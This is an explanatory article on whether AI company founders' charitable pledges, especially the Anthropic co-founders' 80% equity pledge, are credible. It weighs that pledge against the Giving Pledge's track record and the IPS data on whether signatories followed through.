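# How credible are AI lab founders' pledges to give away their wealth?

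## What AI lab founders have promised to give away

Several founders of leading AI companies have publicly promised to give most of their money to charity. The best-known scheme for such promises is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010 to persuade billionaires to give away more than half of their wealth. The AI industry's largest promise, which is separate from the Giving Pledge, comes from the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Each has said they will give away 80% of their shares in the company.

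This promise concerned shares that nobody could trade on a public market until 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's stock began trading on the Nasdaq after the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. At the offer price, 80% of the co-founders' holdings were worth about $112 billion. Charities have already started planning for a windfall, but whether they can rely on it depends first on what the founders promised.

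### The Anthropic pledge

The seven are Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. All left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to start Anthropic in 2021. At least two of them were interested in giving before they were rich. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, retells Kaplan's story of how he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

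The public promise dates from January 2026, when Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI, that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to "donate 80% of our wealth". He argued that AI may take over much of the work people now do and leave its gains in very few hands, which in his view gives wealthy people an obligation to help. He complained that many of them, especially in the technology industry, had come to see philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. He described giving as one of several ways to buy time, and wrote that a problem of this size would ultimately need government action, with progressive taxation as the natural response.

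Anthropic repeated its co-founders' promise in the registration statement that it had to file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In the filing of 26 October, the company wrote that each co-founder had pledged to "dedicate 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

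In January the promise covered "our wealth", which would include houses, cash and other investments, but in October it covered only Anthropic shares. The difference hardly matters as long as nearly everything a founder owns is Anthropic stock, but it would matter a good deal if a founder sold shares and invested the proceeds well. The verb also changed from "donate" to "dedicate", and a founder might dedicate shares to philanthropy but keep them for years without handing them over.

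Anthropic also warned in the filing that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, which are not legally binding and whose timing, amounts and recipients the founders have yet to decide (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). This is the most reliable public evidence of the pledges' legal status, because investors can sue a company over false statements in such a document and its lawyers choose the words accordingly. The wording shows that each founder is free to back out, but not that any of them means to, since careful lawyers would write much the same about a promise the founders fully intended to keep.

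The amounts pledged remain open, even though the headline figure is a percentage, because the founders have not named a date for measuring the wealth it applies to. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) reports that Clark held about 242 million shares before the IPO and planned to sell 3.4 million of them. If the 80% applies to what he held before the sale, he owes about 193.8 million shares. If it applies to what he held afterwards, he owes about 191.1 million. The difference is worth some $226 million at the offer price, though the sale covers less than 2% of his stake. Years of ordinary selling could make the difference much larger without anyone breaking a promise.

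The choice of recipients is just as open. Sataua reports that the founders could give to charities directly or through private foundations (charities that a single donor or family usually funds and controls), donor-advised funds (accounts at a public charity where donors give up the money but advise on grants) or other philanthropic vehicles. According to Pollard, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, the federal savings programme for children, an early sign of how broadly the founders might interpret "philanthropic causes".

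Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding, and people often call him a co-founder, but the company does not count him as one in its filing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). The published pledge therefore does not cover him, and Anthropic has not disclosed the size of his stake.

### How the $112 billion is worked out

The seven stakes are nearly equal, from about 232 million shares for McCandlish to 244 million for Brown. Added together, the holdings in Lichtenberg's table come to 1,685.5 million shares, or roughly 10% of the company. The rest is multiplication:

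- 80% of 1,685.5 million shares is 1,348.4 million shares.
- 1,348.4 million shares at the $83 offer price are worth $111.9 billion.

CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) implies a combined fortune of about $140 billion, 80% of which is again $112 billion. The average founder would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion.

Because the founders promised shares and not dollars, every $1 on the share price adds or removes about $1.35 billion.

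| Price | Per share | Value of the 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Last private funding round, spring 2026 | $58.90 | $79 billion |
| IPO offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $150 billion |
| First day's close, 19 November | $97.17 | $131 billion |
| Close, 20 November | $88.91 | $120 billion |
| Close, 23 November | $87.64 | $118 billion |

*Fortune* reported in December that the stock stood about 45% above the offer price on the 4th, which would put the pledge near $162 billion. The pledge's dollar value depends on the date. It doubled between the spring and December, and it fell by more than $30 billion between the first trade and the close three sessions later.

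The share count is also approximate. It dates from 30 September, before any founder sold stock in the IPO. For each founder, it includes about 2.8 million options and stock units that were due to vest within 60 days, and the options cost money to exercise. These options and stock units make up a little over 1% of the total, so they barely affect the result.

The founders' pledge is separate from the company's own giving, though press reports often combine the two. Lake reports that Anthropic has said the pledge, a company fund holding 5% of its shares and a scheme for matching employees' donations will together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares "to the public good". The founders have pledged 80% of a 10% holding, or about 8% of the company. About two-fifths of the 20% therefore depends on promises that the seven founders could withdraw.

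### What other lab leaders have promised

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed the Giving Pledge in May 2024 with his husband, Oliver Mulherin. His fortune came largely from investments in other start-ups, and he had told a US Senate hearing a year earlier that he held no equity in OpenAI. His pledge applies to his wealth in general, so it would also cover any large stake in OpenAI he later received. It commits him to giving away at least half, while the Anthropic founders promised four-fifths.

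Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, long before AI added to his wealth. In October 2026 he made a second promise, to give American children shares in his rocket company SpaceX, which now also houses his AI business. Unlike the Giving Pledge, which leaves both choices to the signatory, this promise specifies an asset and a class of recipients. It is uncertain how firmly Musk holds to the Giving Pledge. Fortune (2026) recounted reports that the investor Peter Thiel had encouraged him to abandon it, arguing that Bill Gates would otherwise give the money "to left-wing nonprofits". The argument was weak, because signing the pledge doesn't give Gates any money, but both men could treat leaving as a real possibility.

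Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta builds large AI models, has the longest record of pledging among the heads of leading labs. He signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, and in 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. That is a larger percentage than Anthropic's founders have offered, and it has a rough deadline.

Other prominent figures have made no publicly known promise of this kind, including Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google; Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs Google DeepMind; and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president. The lack of a pledge is a poor guide to generosity. Brin has given more than $1 billion to Parkinson's disease research without signing a pledge, while critics of the Giving Pledge say that most of its signatories have yet to follow through.

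### Intent, contract, gift and charter rule

People use "commitment" for at least four different arrangements, and much of the disagreement over founders' promises comes from treating one as another.

People who make a statement of intent can't be sued merely for changing their minds. The company describes the Anthropic pledge as a statement of intent. The Giving Pledge is also one, since its organisers present it as a moral commitment with no legal force.

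In a contract, parties exchange promises, and if one side breaks its promise, the other can ask a court for compensation or, sometimes, an order to perform. A founder would have made a contract by agreeing, for example, to give a named charity a set number of shares by a set date in return for something of value. No Anthropic founder has announced such an agreement.

A completed gift does not depend on a promise. Dario Amodei has made a modest one. Donor-advised funds own 4.6 million Anthropic shares that used to be his, although he still votes them under proxy agreements, Lichtenberg reports. The shares were worth about $380 million at the offer price. He has not said whether he counts them towards his 80%, but if he does, they would cover a little over 2% of it. Two of the company's early backers, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, went much further and moved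 their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025, according to a spokesperson cited by Pollard. Once a gift is complete, the useful questions are what the new owner will do with the shares and how soon.

A corporation's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is its founding legal document, and its rules bind whoever runs the company until the people with the power to amend the charter change them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two such rules. The company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its stockholders' financial interests, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. These rules can shape what the company does with its money and technology, but they do not oblige a founder such as Jared Kaplan to give away his own shares.

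The four arrangements are hard to rank by strength. A completed gift is the hardest to undo, but the money may sit idle in a fund for decades. The parties to a contract can agree to cancel it. It is more useful to ask whether each arrangement is a credible commitment, a promise others can rely on because breaking it is impossible or would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. The economist Thomas Schelling popularized the idea in his work on bargaining and conflict, with examples such as an army that burns the bridge behind it so that its enemy knows it cannot retreat.

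A founder's promise is credible when the legal penalty and damage to reputation from breaking it would together matter more to the founder than the money saved. For an average Anthropic founder, that money was about $16 billion at the offer price, and according to the filing there is no legal penalty. The promise's credibility therefore depends on the damage to reputation, and nothing ensures that this damage would grow as a rising share price increases the amount saved.

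Giving away $16 billion would feel like a smaller loss to a founder than the figure suggests, however, because someone who keeps $4 billion can buy little more with the next $16 billion except influence. A founder who wants the money to do good also gains something by giving it. Both factors make founders more likely to keep their word, but they add less to a pledge's credibility, because outsiders cannot see how much a founder values giving, and the founder may come to value it less. Many people have given away fortunes without being forced to, and a revocable pledge can still be paid in full. Until the founder transfers the shares, a charity can judge the pledge only by the founder's character and public standing.

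### Five questions to ask of any commitment

We can judge how specific and binding a promise is by asking how much is owed, by when, to whom, who can enforce it, and who can change it. The same questions apply to a company's charter, a cap on investors' profits, or a billionaire's letter. The answers for the Anthropic founders' pledge and the Giving Pledge follow.

| Question | Anthropic founders' pledge | Giving Pledge |
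|---|---|---|
| How much? | 80% of personal Anthropic equity, with no date for measuring it | More than half of total wealth, with no date for measuring it |
| By when? | No date | During the signatory's life or in their will |
| To whom? | "Philanthropic causes" of the founder's choosing | Charitable causes of the signatory's choosing |
| Who can enforce it? | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can change it? | Each founder, alone | Each signatory, alone |

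The Anthropic pledge is more exact than the Giving Pledge. It covers a higher percentage of a single asset, one whose price anyone can look up, and the company has published how many shares each founder holds. Outsiders will be able to track much of what happens to those shares, at least while the founders are senior enough to have to report their transactions. Giving Pledge signatories may own private companies, land and art that nobody outside the family can value, so critics may struggle to prove a shortfall.

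The Giving Pledge is slightly better on timing because it sets the signatory's death as an outer limit. The Anthropic founders have set no limit, and a lock-up on their shares rules out large sales in the first months after the IPO. Timing affects how much their promise is worth, yet they would keep it in full whether they gave $112 billion in one year or spread it evenly over twenty. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, by a count that Canelakes cites. Giving everything in one year would equal about 18% of that total, while the twenty-year schedule would come to $5.6 billion a year, or less than 1%.

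Neither pledge names a recipient, so no particular charity can say that a founder owes it money, and no outsider has an obvious claim to enforce. Each founder can also change the terms of their own pledge. The seven Anthropic founders each made the promise individually, so if one withdrew, the other six would be no less committed, though they might find it easier to withdraw too.

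## Four views of what the pledges are worth

Nobody disputes that the Anthropic founders could withdraw their pledges at any time, but people draw different conclusions from that. Some trust the founders to give the money away anyway, while others regard the pledges as empty promises. A third group thinks the founders are sincere but should make the pledges binding in case they change their minds. Critics of large-scale philanthropy worry less about whether the founders follow through, because even if they do, seven people would decide how to spend wealth that the critics think the public should control.

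### The case for trusting the founders

When Dario Amodei announced the pledge, he justified it by arguing that democracy depends on the economy's need for ordinary people's work. If AI does that work instead, people lose their leverage, and a few very rich owners could control government policy. He thought AI might create personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars. Even in the late nineteenth century, he wrote, industrialists such as John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie felt that society had contributed enormously to their success and that they had to give something back. He concluded that those who profit most from AI "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power".

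Someone who trusts the founders could put the case like this:

1. The founders made their promise in public, before they could easily spend the money, and they repeated it after their fortunes had grown.
2. Several of them cared about giving long before they were rich.
3. Breaking the promise would cost them the respect of staff and peers, many of whom are giving away shares of their own.
4. People with old convictions and a reputation to lose usually keep promises of this kind, so the founders will probably give most of what they pledged.

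Decent evidence supports the first two premises. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore 2026) cited a Forbes estimate that each founder had about $3.7 billion in January. By the IPO the figure was about $20 billion. The founders could have let the promise lapse in between, but they let the company repeat it to investors. The repeated version was narrower and came with a warning that they could revoke it.

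As a physics student at Princeton, Amodei wrote in *My donation for 2009* that he considered it important to give away a significant part of his income. The piece was a guest post for GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches which charities do the most good per dollar. Lorenzo Buonanno cited it in June 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement to direct donations where they help most, in a comment on *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately* (2026) by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Buonanno pointed out that Amodei's post mentions $10,000 to GiveWell alone, probably well over a tenth of a graduate student's income.

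He was more impressed by GiveWell's board records, which show that Daniela Amodei is an active member and evaluates the chief executive. Board work is better evidence than an interview because it takes time and brings almost no publicity. It also shows that she is interested in charity now, while her brother's donation as a student in 2009 only shows what he cared about then.

The premise about reputation is weaker than it looks because the pledge has no deadline. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, and Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, so a founder who kept everything would have to face those colleagues. But a founder can always promise to give later, and colleagues may never be able to accuse anyone of breaking the pledge.

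Some funders and charities are already acting as if the money will come. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna started, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July because it expected much more funding for such work, Pollard reports. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, is building up a supply of mobile phones so it can pay many more people. Bentham's Bulldog used to recommend saving money to donate later, but now recommends giving soon, before the new donors fund the best opportunities.

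These decisions are costly, so they are better evidence of belief than praise would be, but they are not quite evidence of trust in the founders. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 debate, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, estimated that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's donors would together have perhaps $400 billion for philanthropy. About half of that belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The pledge by Anthropic's seven founders was worth about $79 billion at the share price then, or a fifth of the total. Berger could assume that all seven would back out and still expect about $320 billion. He said the risk that AI wealth never reaches charity is real, but not one he loses sleep over.

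Benjamin Soskis, a historian at the Urban Institute, sees some reason for optimism. He told Pollard that few tech executives have managed to "empty the safe", but that people with AI wealth sense extreme danger and promise, which should make them act faster.

### The case that the pledges are cheap talk

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and does not bind the sender. It can be perfectly true. Listeners can learn from it if the speaker has no reason to mislead them, but a billionaire who promises to give has several. The argument runs as follows:

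1. No court, regulator or charity can make a founder pay.
2. A founder enjoys the goodwill from a promise immediately, but bears the cost only when paying.
3. Most billionaires who made comparable promises have not kept them.
4. The founders have done little in public that clearly sets them apart from those billionaires.
5. Outsiders should therefore expect much less than 80% until the shares change hands.

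The usual evidence for the third premise comes from the Institute for Policy Studies (IPS), a progressive think tank. According to IPS's *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), only 8 of the 22 American signatories who had died had given away at least half of their wealth. IPS also lists what billionaires gain from philanthropy, including tax relief, influence over nonprofits and good press, and asks why they would give these up voluntarily.

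Marcus Abramovitch argued against the founders in the same forum thread. He wrote that, as far as he knew, they had said nothing about philanthropy in more than three years. This was wrong, since Amodei had published his essay just over four months earlier and Kaplan had talked about charity at a Hertz Foundation event in April 2025. Another commenter, Nick Laing, pointed to an interview with Oprah Winfrey in which Daniela Amodei linked the 80% pledge to the company's mission.

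Abramovitch dismissed the interview as ordinary public relations. His better argument was that billionaires often talk about their future generosity, so more talk can't show which of them will give. He added that the founders had distanced themselves from effective altruism, the movement many of them once belonged to. He would be impressed if the seven together sold $1 billion of stock and gave all the proceeds to named organisations. He thinks much better of Anthropic's employees, some of whom have already started giving, and he would rather add up actual donations than start from the amount the founders promised and discount it.

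Other sceptics have made similar complaints about the Public Benefit Fund, Anthropic's own giving vehicle. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, quote Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who accused Anthropic of trying to "curry public favor while still holding control". Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, thought the announcement was more a statement of intent than an action. His point applies even more strongly to the founders' pledge, because Anthropic has transferred shares to the fund, although it owns the fund outright, while the founders as a group have announced no transfer.

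Buonanno and Abramovitch mainly disagree about how closely the founders resemble other billionaires. In the IPS figures, 8 pledges were kept for every 14 that were not. A reader who starts from those odds and wants to be 75% sure that a founder will keep the pledge, which means odds of 3 to 1, needs evidence that is about five times as common among people who keep such pledges as among people who don't (3 ÷ (8/14) = 5.25). Having given away a large part of one's income as a student might be strong enough evidence. A general interest in philanthropy surely isn't, because many people who signed the Giving Pledge were already donors.

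### The bet on Amodei's donations

Buonanno asked Abramovitch whether he would bet on the founders giving more than $1 billion before 2030. On 9 June 2026, Abramovitch offered a narrower bet, at even odds, that Dario Amodei would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027. Amodei's own account of his giving would settle the bet, but only money he had actually transferred would count. Gifts to any 501(c)(3) would qualify, a US legal category for charities that includes private foundations and the organisations that run donor-advised funds.

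Buonanno did not take the bet in his reply. He noted that each of the seven founders was probably worth more than $10 billion, so others might give a lot even if Dario Amodei did not. He also thought they might not give until after 2027, either because they were waiting for a critical moment in AI's development or because they had strong reasons to spend their capital on "winning the race".

The bet does not imply strong doubt, because a person can sensibly offer even odds while thinking a win only slightly more likely than a loss. The IPO has also made it easier for Abramovitch to win. According to Canelakes, the founders' lock-up lasts for up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, with some shares eligible for release around day 180. That is 17 May 2027, two weeks before the deadline. If the lock-up covers gifts as well as sales, as the restrictions on many employees do, Amodei may have little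 time to act.

An average founder could afford $1 billion, which at the offer price is about 12 million shares, or 5% of their holding. The 4.6 million shares that Amodei has already given to donor-advised funds would cover more than a third of the $1 billion, but Abramovitch did not specify whether earlier gifts would count.

Amodei could therefore give less than $1 billion by the deadline and still pay his pledge in full over the following decades. Giving more would be much stronger evidence, because he would have given away a huge sum almost as soon as he could, with no legal duty to do so.

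### The case for binding the pledges

Some members of the effective altruism movement have suggested asking the founders to make their pledges legally binding, or pressing them to do so. This doesn't require any doubt about the founders' honesty:

1. A person can sincerely promise a gift and later lose the will to make it.
2. Family, advisers, new beliefs and the needs of a company can all give a founder reasons to keep the money or wait.
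3. Without a deadline, a founder can wait indefinitely without breaking the promise.
4. Founders who intend to pay lose little by binding themselves, and charities gain a promise they can plan around.
5. The founders should therefore bind themselves now, while they still want to give.

Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, support much of this diagnosis from experience. Nick Allardice runs GiveDirectly, and David Goldberg founded Founders Pledge, an organisation that encourages entrepreneurs to commit part of their wealth to charity. They describe donors who sincerely want to help but feel disoriented when their shares become money. Lawyers, financial advisers and colleagues all offer opinions, and some donors go back to work without acting. Allardice and Goldberg call the results of the Giving Pledge "underwhelming", but they blame the financial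 industry's incentives more than the donors. They propose making funds pay out faster and helping donors find good charities. Neither change would stop a founder from withdrawing from a pledge.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, told the Asterisk audience that even wealthy people tend to give only 1% to 1.5% a year, while forecasts of AI giving assume about 10%. A founder with an undated pledge who gave away 1.5% of the original stake each year would need 53 years to reach 80%, compared with eight years at 10%. Reich also saw a reason why AI donors might hurry. If they really believe that AI will bring abundance within 10 or 20 years, they should want to give before then, while people still need the money.

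The argument depends mostly on the premise that a sincere founder loses little by making the pledge binding. A founder who plans to pay gives up only the freedom to change their mind, while one who doesn't would give up about $16 billion at the offer price. Outsiders could therefore learn something from a founder's willingness to sign that they couldn't learn from an interview. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because honest donors may also want to stay flexible in case they find better causes or the share price collapses.

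Founders could keep much of that flexibility by fixing the amount and a final date but leaving the choice of charities open. They also don't need to keep most of their shares to keep their influence. Sataua explains that under the company's voting rules, a founder could give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how the founders' controlling votes are cast. A founder who fulfilled the pledge would keep 20%, ten times as much as the rules require.

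Binding pledges would matter to charities because, as Abramovitch pointed out, a new organisation can't hire people with money that may arrive someday, and it takes years to learn how to spend large sums well. John Salter, another commenter in the June thread, had spoken to about half a dozen founders of global wellbeing charities. All were either looking for income from sources other than donors or accepting that one failed grant application could force them to close or dismiss most of their staff. None had noticed new interest from Anthropic staff. Anthropic's founders could not have sold shares on a public market then, so this was not a sign of bad faith, but the charities Salter described had not yet benefited from the expected billions.

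### The case for public control

Reich is the author of *Just Giving*, a book on philanthropy's place in a democracy. In the Asterisk debate he defined big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". On his account, this is a use of power, so the public owes it scrutiny and does not owe it gratitude. People who put public control first build on that idea:

1. AI may make a few people so rich that they have power over public life.
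2. When they choose which causes to fund, they exercise that power, and tax breaks make the public share the cost.
3. Voters did not choose these donors and cannot remove them.
4. Even the richest donor cannot provide a successful programme to everyone forever, which usually takes a government.
5. How society taxes or owns AI wealth therefore matters more than whether the founders keep their pledges.

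IPS goes furthest towards this conclusion. It estimates that the public subsidises large donations by as much as 74 cents per dollar through lower taxes, and it wants to tax wealth heavily enough to stop such fortunes from accumulating. Reich accepts much of the reasoning but thinks donors can usefully pay for long experiments that politicians would avoid, as long as they then ask a democratic public to adopt what works.

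Some people favour public ownership over taxation. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 to discuss giving the public a stake in AI companies through a wealth fund. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund in April.

Berger replied to Reich that the electorate leaves many people out. The main beneficiaries of a malaria vaccine do not vote in American elections, and they have too little money to interest drug companies. Farm animals have no vote either, nor do people who would move to a city if it built more housing. He sees a billionaire's gift as broadly the same kind of act as a small donor's, an attempt to improve the world according to one's own values. Reich answered that this does not entitle the donor to tax subsidies and limited accountability.

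Berger is right that public control would not guarantee better spending. He put the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid at about $40 billion a year, roughly what he expects all the new AI donors to give annually. The government could have made those cuts even if it had already taxed that wealth. But his examples do not answer the objection about power, because donors can also spend on causes that serve themselves.

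### Amodei's position on taxation

Amodei agrees with part of the case for public control. In January he called for a progressive tax, which he suggested could apply generally or to AI companies in particular. He told fellow billionaires that it was in their interest to support a well-designed tax, because otherwise they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". He said that badly designed wealth taxes would miss the real problem.

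He was more specific in June 2026, Huamani reports, writing that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, the government could fund a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Anthropic's accompanying policy proposals also mentioned public wealth funds and ways of sharing company equity if unemployment rose to unprecedented levels.

It would therefore be unfair to call the pledge Amodei's alternative to taxation. But his two proposals conflict because, as Berger explained, a donor who gives away shares that have risen in value pays no capital gains tax on them. If the founders keep their pledges by donating shares directly, a higher capital gains tax would mostly miss the 80% they pledged and apply to whatever they sell from the rest.

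Amodei's record on giving up power is mixed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, but according to Anthropic, a company the founders jointly own has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Amodei has not publicly taken up the proposal to make the pledges binding.

### The facts in dispute

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much say a donor should have over public life. Much of the rest turns on six questions of fact:

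1. Do people who make such pledges keep them? Abramovitch's scepticism rests mostly on the record of earlier billionaires, so it would weaken if that record were better than IPS reports, or if the Anthropic founders differed in ways that predict giving.
2. Does the resolve to give last as years pass and fortunes grow? If it usually does, Amodei's student donation is a good sign and the founders have less need to bind themselves.
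3. Does pledged money reach public use? A founder could fulfil the pledge, and defeat Abramovitch's bet, with a gift to a fund that pays out nothing for decades.
4. Can a founder make a pledge binding? The argument for doing so fails if courts would not enforce the promise or if the founder could easily undo it.
5. Do binding structures hold better than personal promises? Companies and trusts have also made formal commitments about AI wealth, and the people in charge may be able to rewrite them when enough money is at stake.
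6. Would it matter if the founders kept their pledges? If $112 billion in gifts would barely change who holds power or who pays for the costs of AI, IPS is right to put taxation first.

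## Have Giving Pledge signatories kept their promises?

The Giving Pledge is the closest precedent for AI founders' promises, because rich people have been signing it publicly since 2010 and some of them have died. Sceptics cite the fullest available count, which found that 8 of the 22 American signatories who had died kept the pledge. Most living signatories have given well under half their wealth, but they have not broken the pledge, because they can still give the rest in their wills.

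### What signatories agree to

Giving Pledge signatories promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The promise is not legally binding, and according to The Giving Pledge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the scheme does not oversee its members. It is open to people worth at least $1 billion, or who would be if they hadn't given so much away. Gifts to a signatory's own foundation or to a donor-advised fund count, but political donations do not. Signatories can publish a letter explaining their reasons, but nobody asks them to report what they give.

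Seven Gates Foundation employees ran the Giving Pledge in 2019, and the foundation had never formally evaluated it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has the Giving Pledge Changed Giving?* (2019). Bill and Melinda Gates had first considered asking billionaires to give big, give smart, give now and give to reduce inequity. Buffett objected because he did not like preaching to people. The three settled on asking for half of each signatory's wealth, which Gates called a "low bar" that would encourage people to join. They also dropped "give now", so the pledge sets no deadline during a signatory's lifetime.

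By mid-2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed the pledge, 194 of them American. Signatories made up about 14% of US billionaires in 2010 and 13% in 2025, so the idea has not spread much among the American rich.

### How IPS measured the giving

Since the organisers do not track gifts, outsiders have to estimate them. For the most thorough attempt, published in July 2025, IPS took its data from the tax returns that private foundations must publish, lists of large donations, wealth estimates by *Forbes* and press reports. It counted actual gifts where it could, and treated a couple who signed together as one signatory. It then worked out how much of the fortune each signatory had given away:

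share given = gifts ÷ (current wealth + gifts)

A signatory who has given away $3 billion and still has $7 billion scores 30%. IPS considers the pledge fulfilled at 50% and counts gifts to the signatory's own foundation.

It examined two groups. The first was the 57 American signatories from 2010, who had had the most time to give. Fourteen had died, 11 were alive but no longer billionaires, and 32 were still billionaires. IPS found that those 32:

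- were worth $908 billion together, 283% more than in 2010, or 166% more after inflation
- had given away 17.8% of their wealth on average
- would have to give another $367 billion for all of them to reach half.

John Arnold, who traded natural gas at Enron and then ran a hedge fund, and his wife, Laura, were the only couple among the 32 to have given away more than half of their wealth. They had given away $4.76 billion, or 62% of the total, and had $2.93 billion left.

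The other group was the 22 American signatories who had died, whatever year they signed.

### Where "9 of 256" comes from

Lutz (2025), in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*, covered the findings for *Fortune*, with a headline that only 9 of the 256 billionaires had followed through on their pledges. Burleigh (2025), in *America’s billionaires are worth $5.7 trillion*, repeated the number a month later. The nine are the Arnolds, counted as one, and the eight dead signatories who gave at least half of their wealth.

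IPS scored 54 signatories, 32 living and 22 dead, and found that nine of them (17%) had kept their pledges. Dividing nine by all 256 signatories gives 3.5%, but that total includes 202 people IPS didn't score: 62 foreign signatories, 129 living Americans who signed after 2010, and 11 who signed in 2010 but were no longer billionaires.

Leaving out those 11 probably makes the record look worse than it is. Lutz wrote that they dropped off the list mainly for reasons other than giving, but IPS concluded that seven of them dropped off largely because they gave so much away. David and Barbara Green, for example, gave away ownership of their craft-store chain, Hobby Lobby, in 2022. If all seven had given at least half and the other four had not, the count would be 16 of 65, or 25%.

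Even this count treats 35 living signatories as failures, although their promises are not yet due. Buffett, who is in his nineties, scores about 25% on the IPS formula. In *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010), he promised to give away more than 99% of his wealth "during my lifetime or at death", so nobody can say yet whether he will keep that promise.

### The signatories who have died

The pledge effectively comes due at death, so the best evidence on whether people keep it is the record of the 22 signatories who have died. Eight of them (36%) kept it. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, one of the 22 lost a fortune for reasons other than giving, and the figure is 38% without that person.

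The eight were three couples (the Sandlers, the Stanleys and the Stowers) and five individuals (T. Boone Pickens, Victoria Sant, Lorry Lokey, Barron Hilton and Chuck Feeney), according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025). Only Feeney, who co-founded the retailer Duty Free Shoppers, gave away everything while alive. He gave $8 billion through his foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, which spent all its money and closed in 2020, three years before he died.

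But the pledge did not cause Feeney's generosity. He first refused to sign, saying "I cannot pledge that which I already had given", and signed later, partly to urge others to give sooner. Hilton, the hotel heir, had announced a $1.2 billion gift in 2007, three years before he signed. Pickens, an oil investor, gave away about $1 billion, but he passed the halfway mark partly because his investments lost about half their value in the 2007–2009 recession. He had $500 million left when he died.

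Some of the others fell short because they had already set money aside for their families. David Rockefeller, the banker, was worth $3.3 billion when he died in 2017, but most of it was in trusts for his children and only about $700 million went to charity. Albert Lee Ueltschi, who made his money in pilot training, signed the pledge a month before he died, when he had already moved about half his assets into trusts for his heirs. IPS estimates that he gave 16%.

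The count could still rise because large estates take years to settle. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had given away $2 billion when he died in 2018 with $20 billion left. IPS found that his estate had since given almost $1 billion to his foundation, and classed him as falling short. But Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that the estate made a $3.1 billion bequest in 2025. That brings the total to about $6 billion, or 28% of his $22 billion fortune. His sister, who runs the estate, could still bring it past half.

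IPS also made mistakes in its figures for signatories who have died. Its formula adds gifts to wealth at death, but a bequest is already part of that wealth, so the formula counts it twice. Someone who gave nothing while alive and left 60% to charity would score 37.5% and appear to have broken the pledge. IPS seems to have avoided this problem for Hilton but not for Rockefeller, whose score rises from 34% to about 40%, still less than half, when his bequest is counted once. The correction wouldn't change the result for any of the dead signatories IPS describes in detail, though it might for others. IPS also reports that the 22 were worth $43.4 billion when they died and that 14 of them were worth $59 billion, but these figures can't both be right.

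### Other ways to count

The Arnolds are the only living signatories IPS counts as having kept the pledge, and they qualify only because IPS includes money they gave to their own foundation. *Forbes* counts only money that has reached charities, leaving out what is still in private foundations and donor-advised funds (ProPakistani, 2026). Using *Forbes* figures, Fortune (2025) put the Arnolds' giving at just over $2 billion, or about 42% of their wealth. That is less than the half required by the pledge, though the same article praised them as the only couple to have kept it.

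Under the Pledge's rules, gifts to a signatory's foundation count, which favours the Arnolds. Bella DeVaan, one of the IPS researchers, doubts that they should be enough. In eJewishPhilanthropy's *‘Old enough for a driver’s permit’*, she pointed out that many of the dead signatories' gifts went to foundations that families still partly control. About 80% of the $206 billion that IPS traced to the 2010 signatories went to private foundations, which can hold money for decades.

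The answer also depends on when we measure wealth. The table compares each signatory's giving with their wealth in 2010 and their total in 2025, using wealth and giving estimates from IPS and, for Buffett and Gates in 2010, The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

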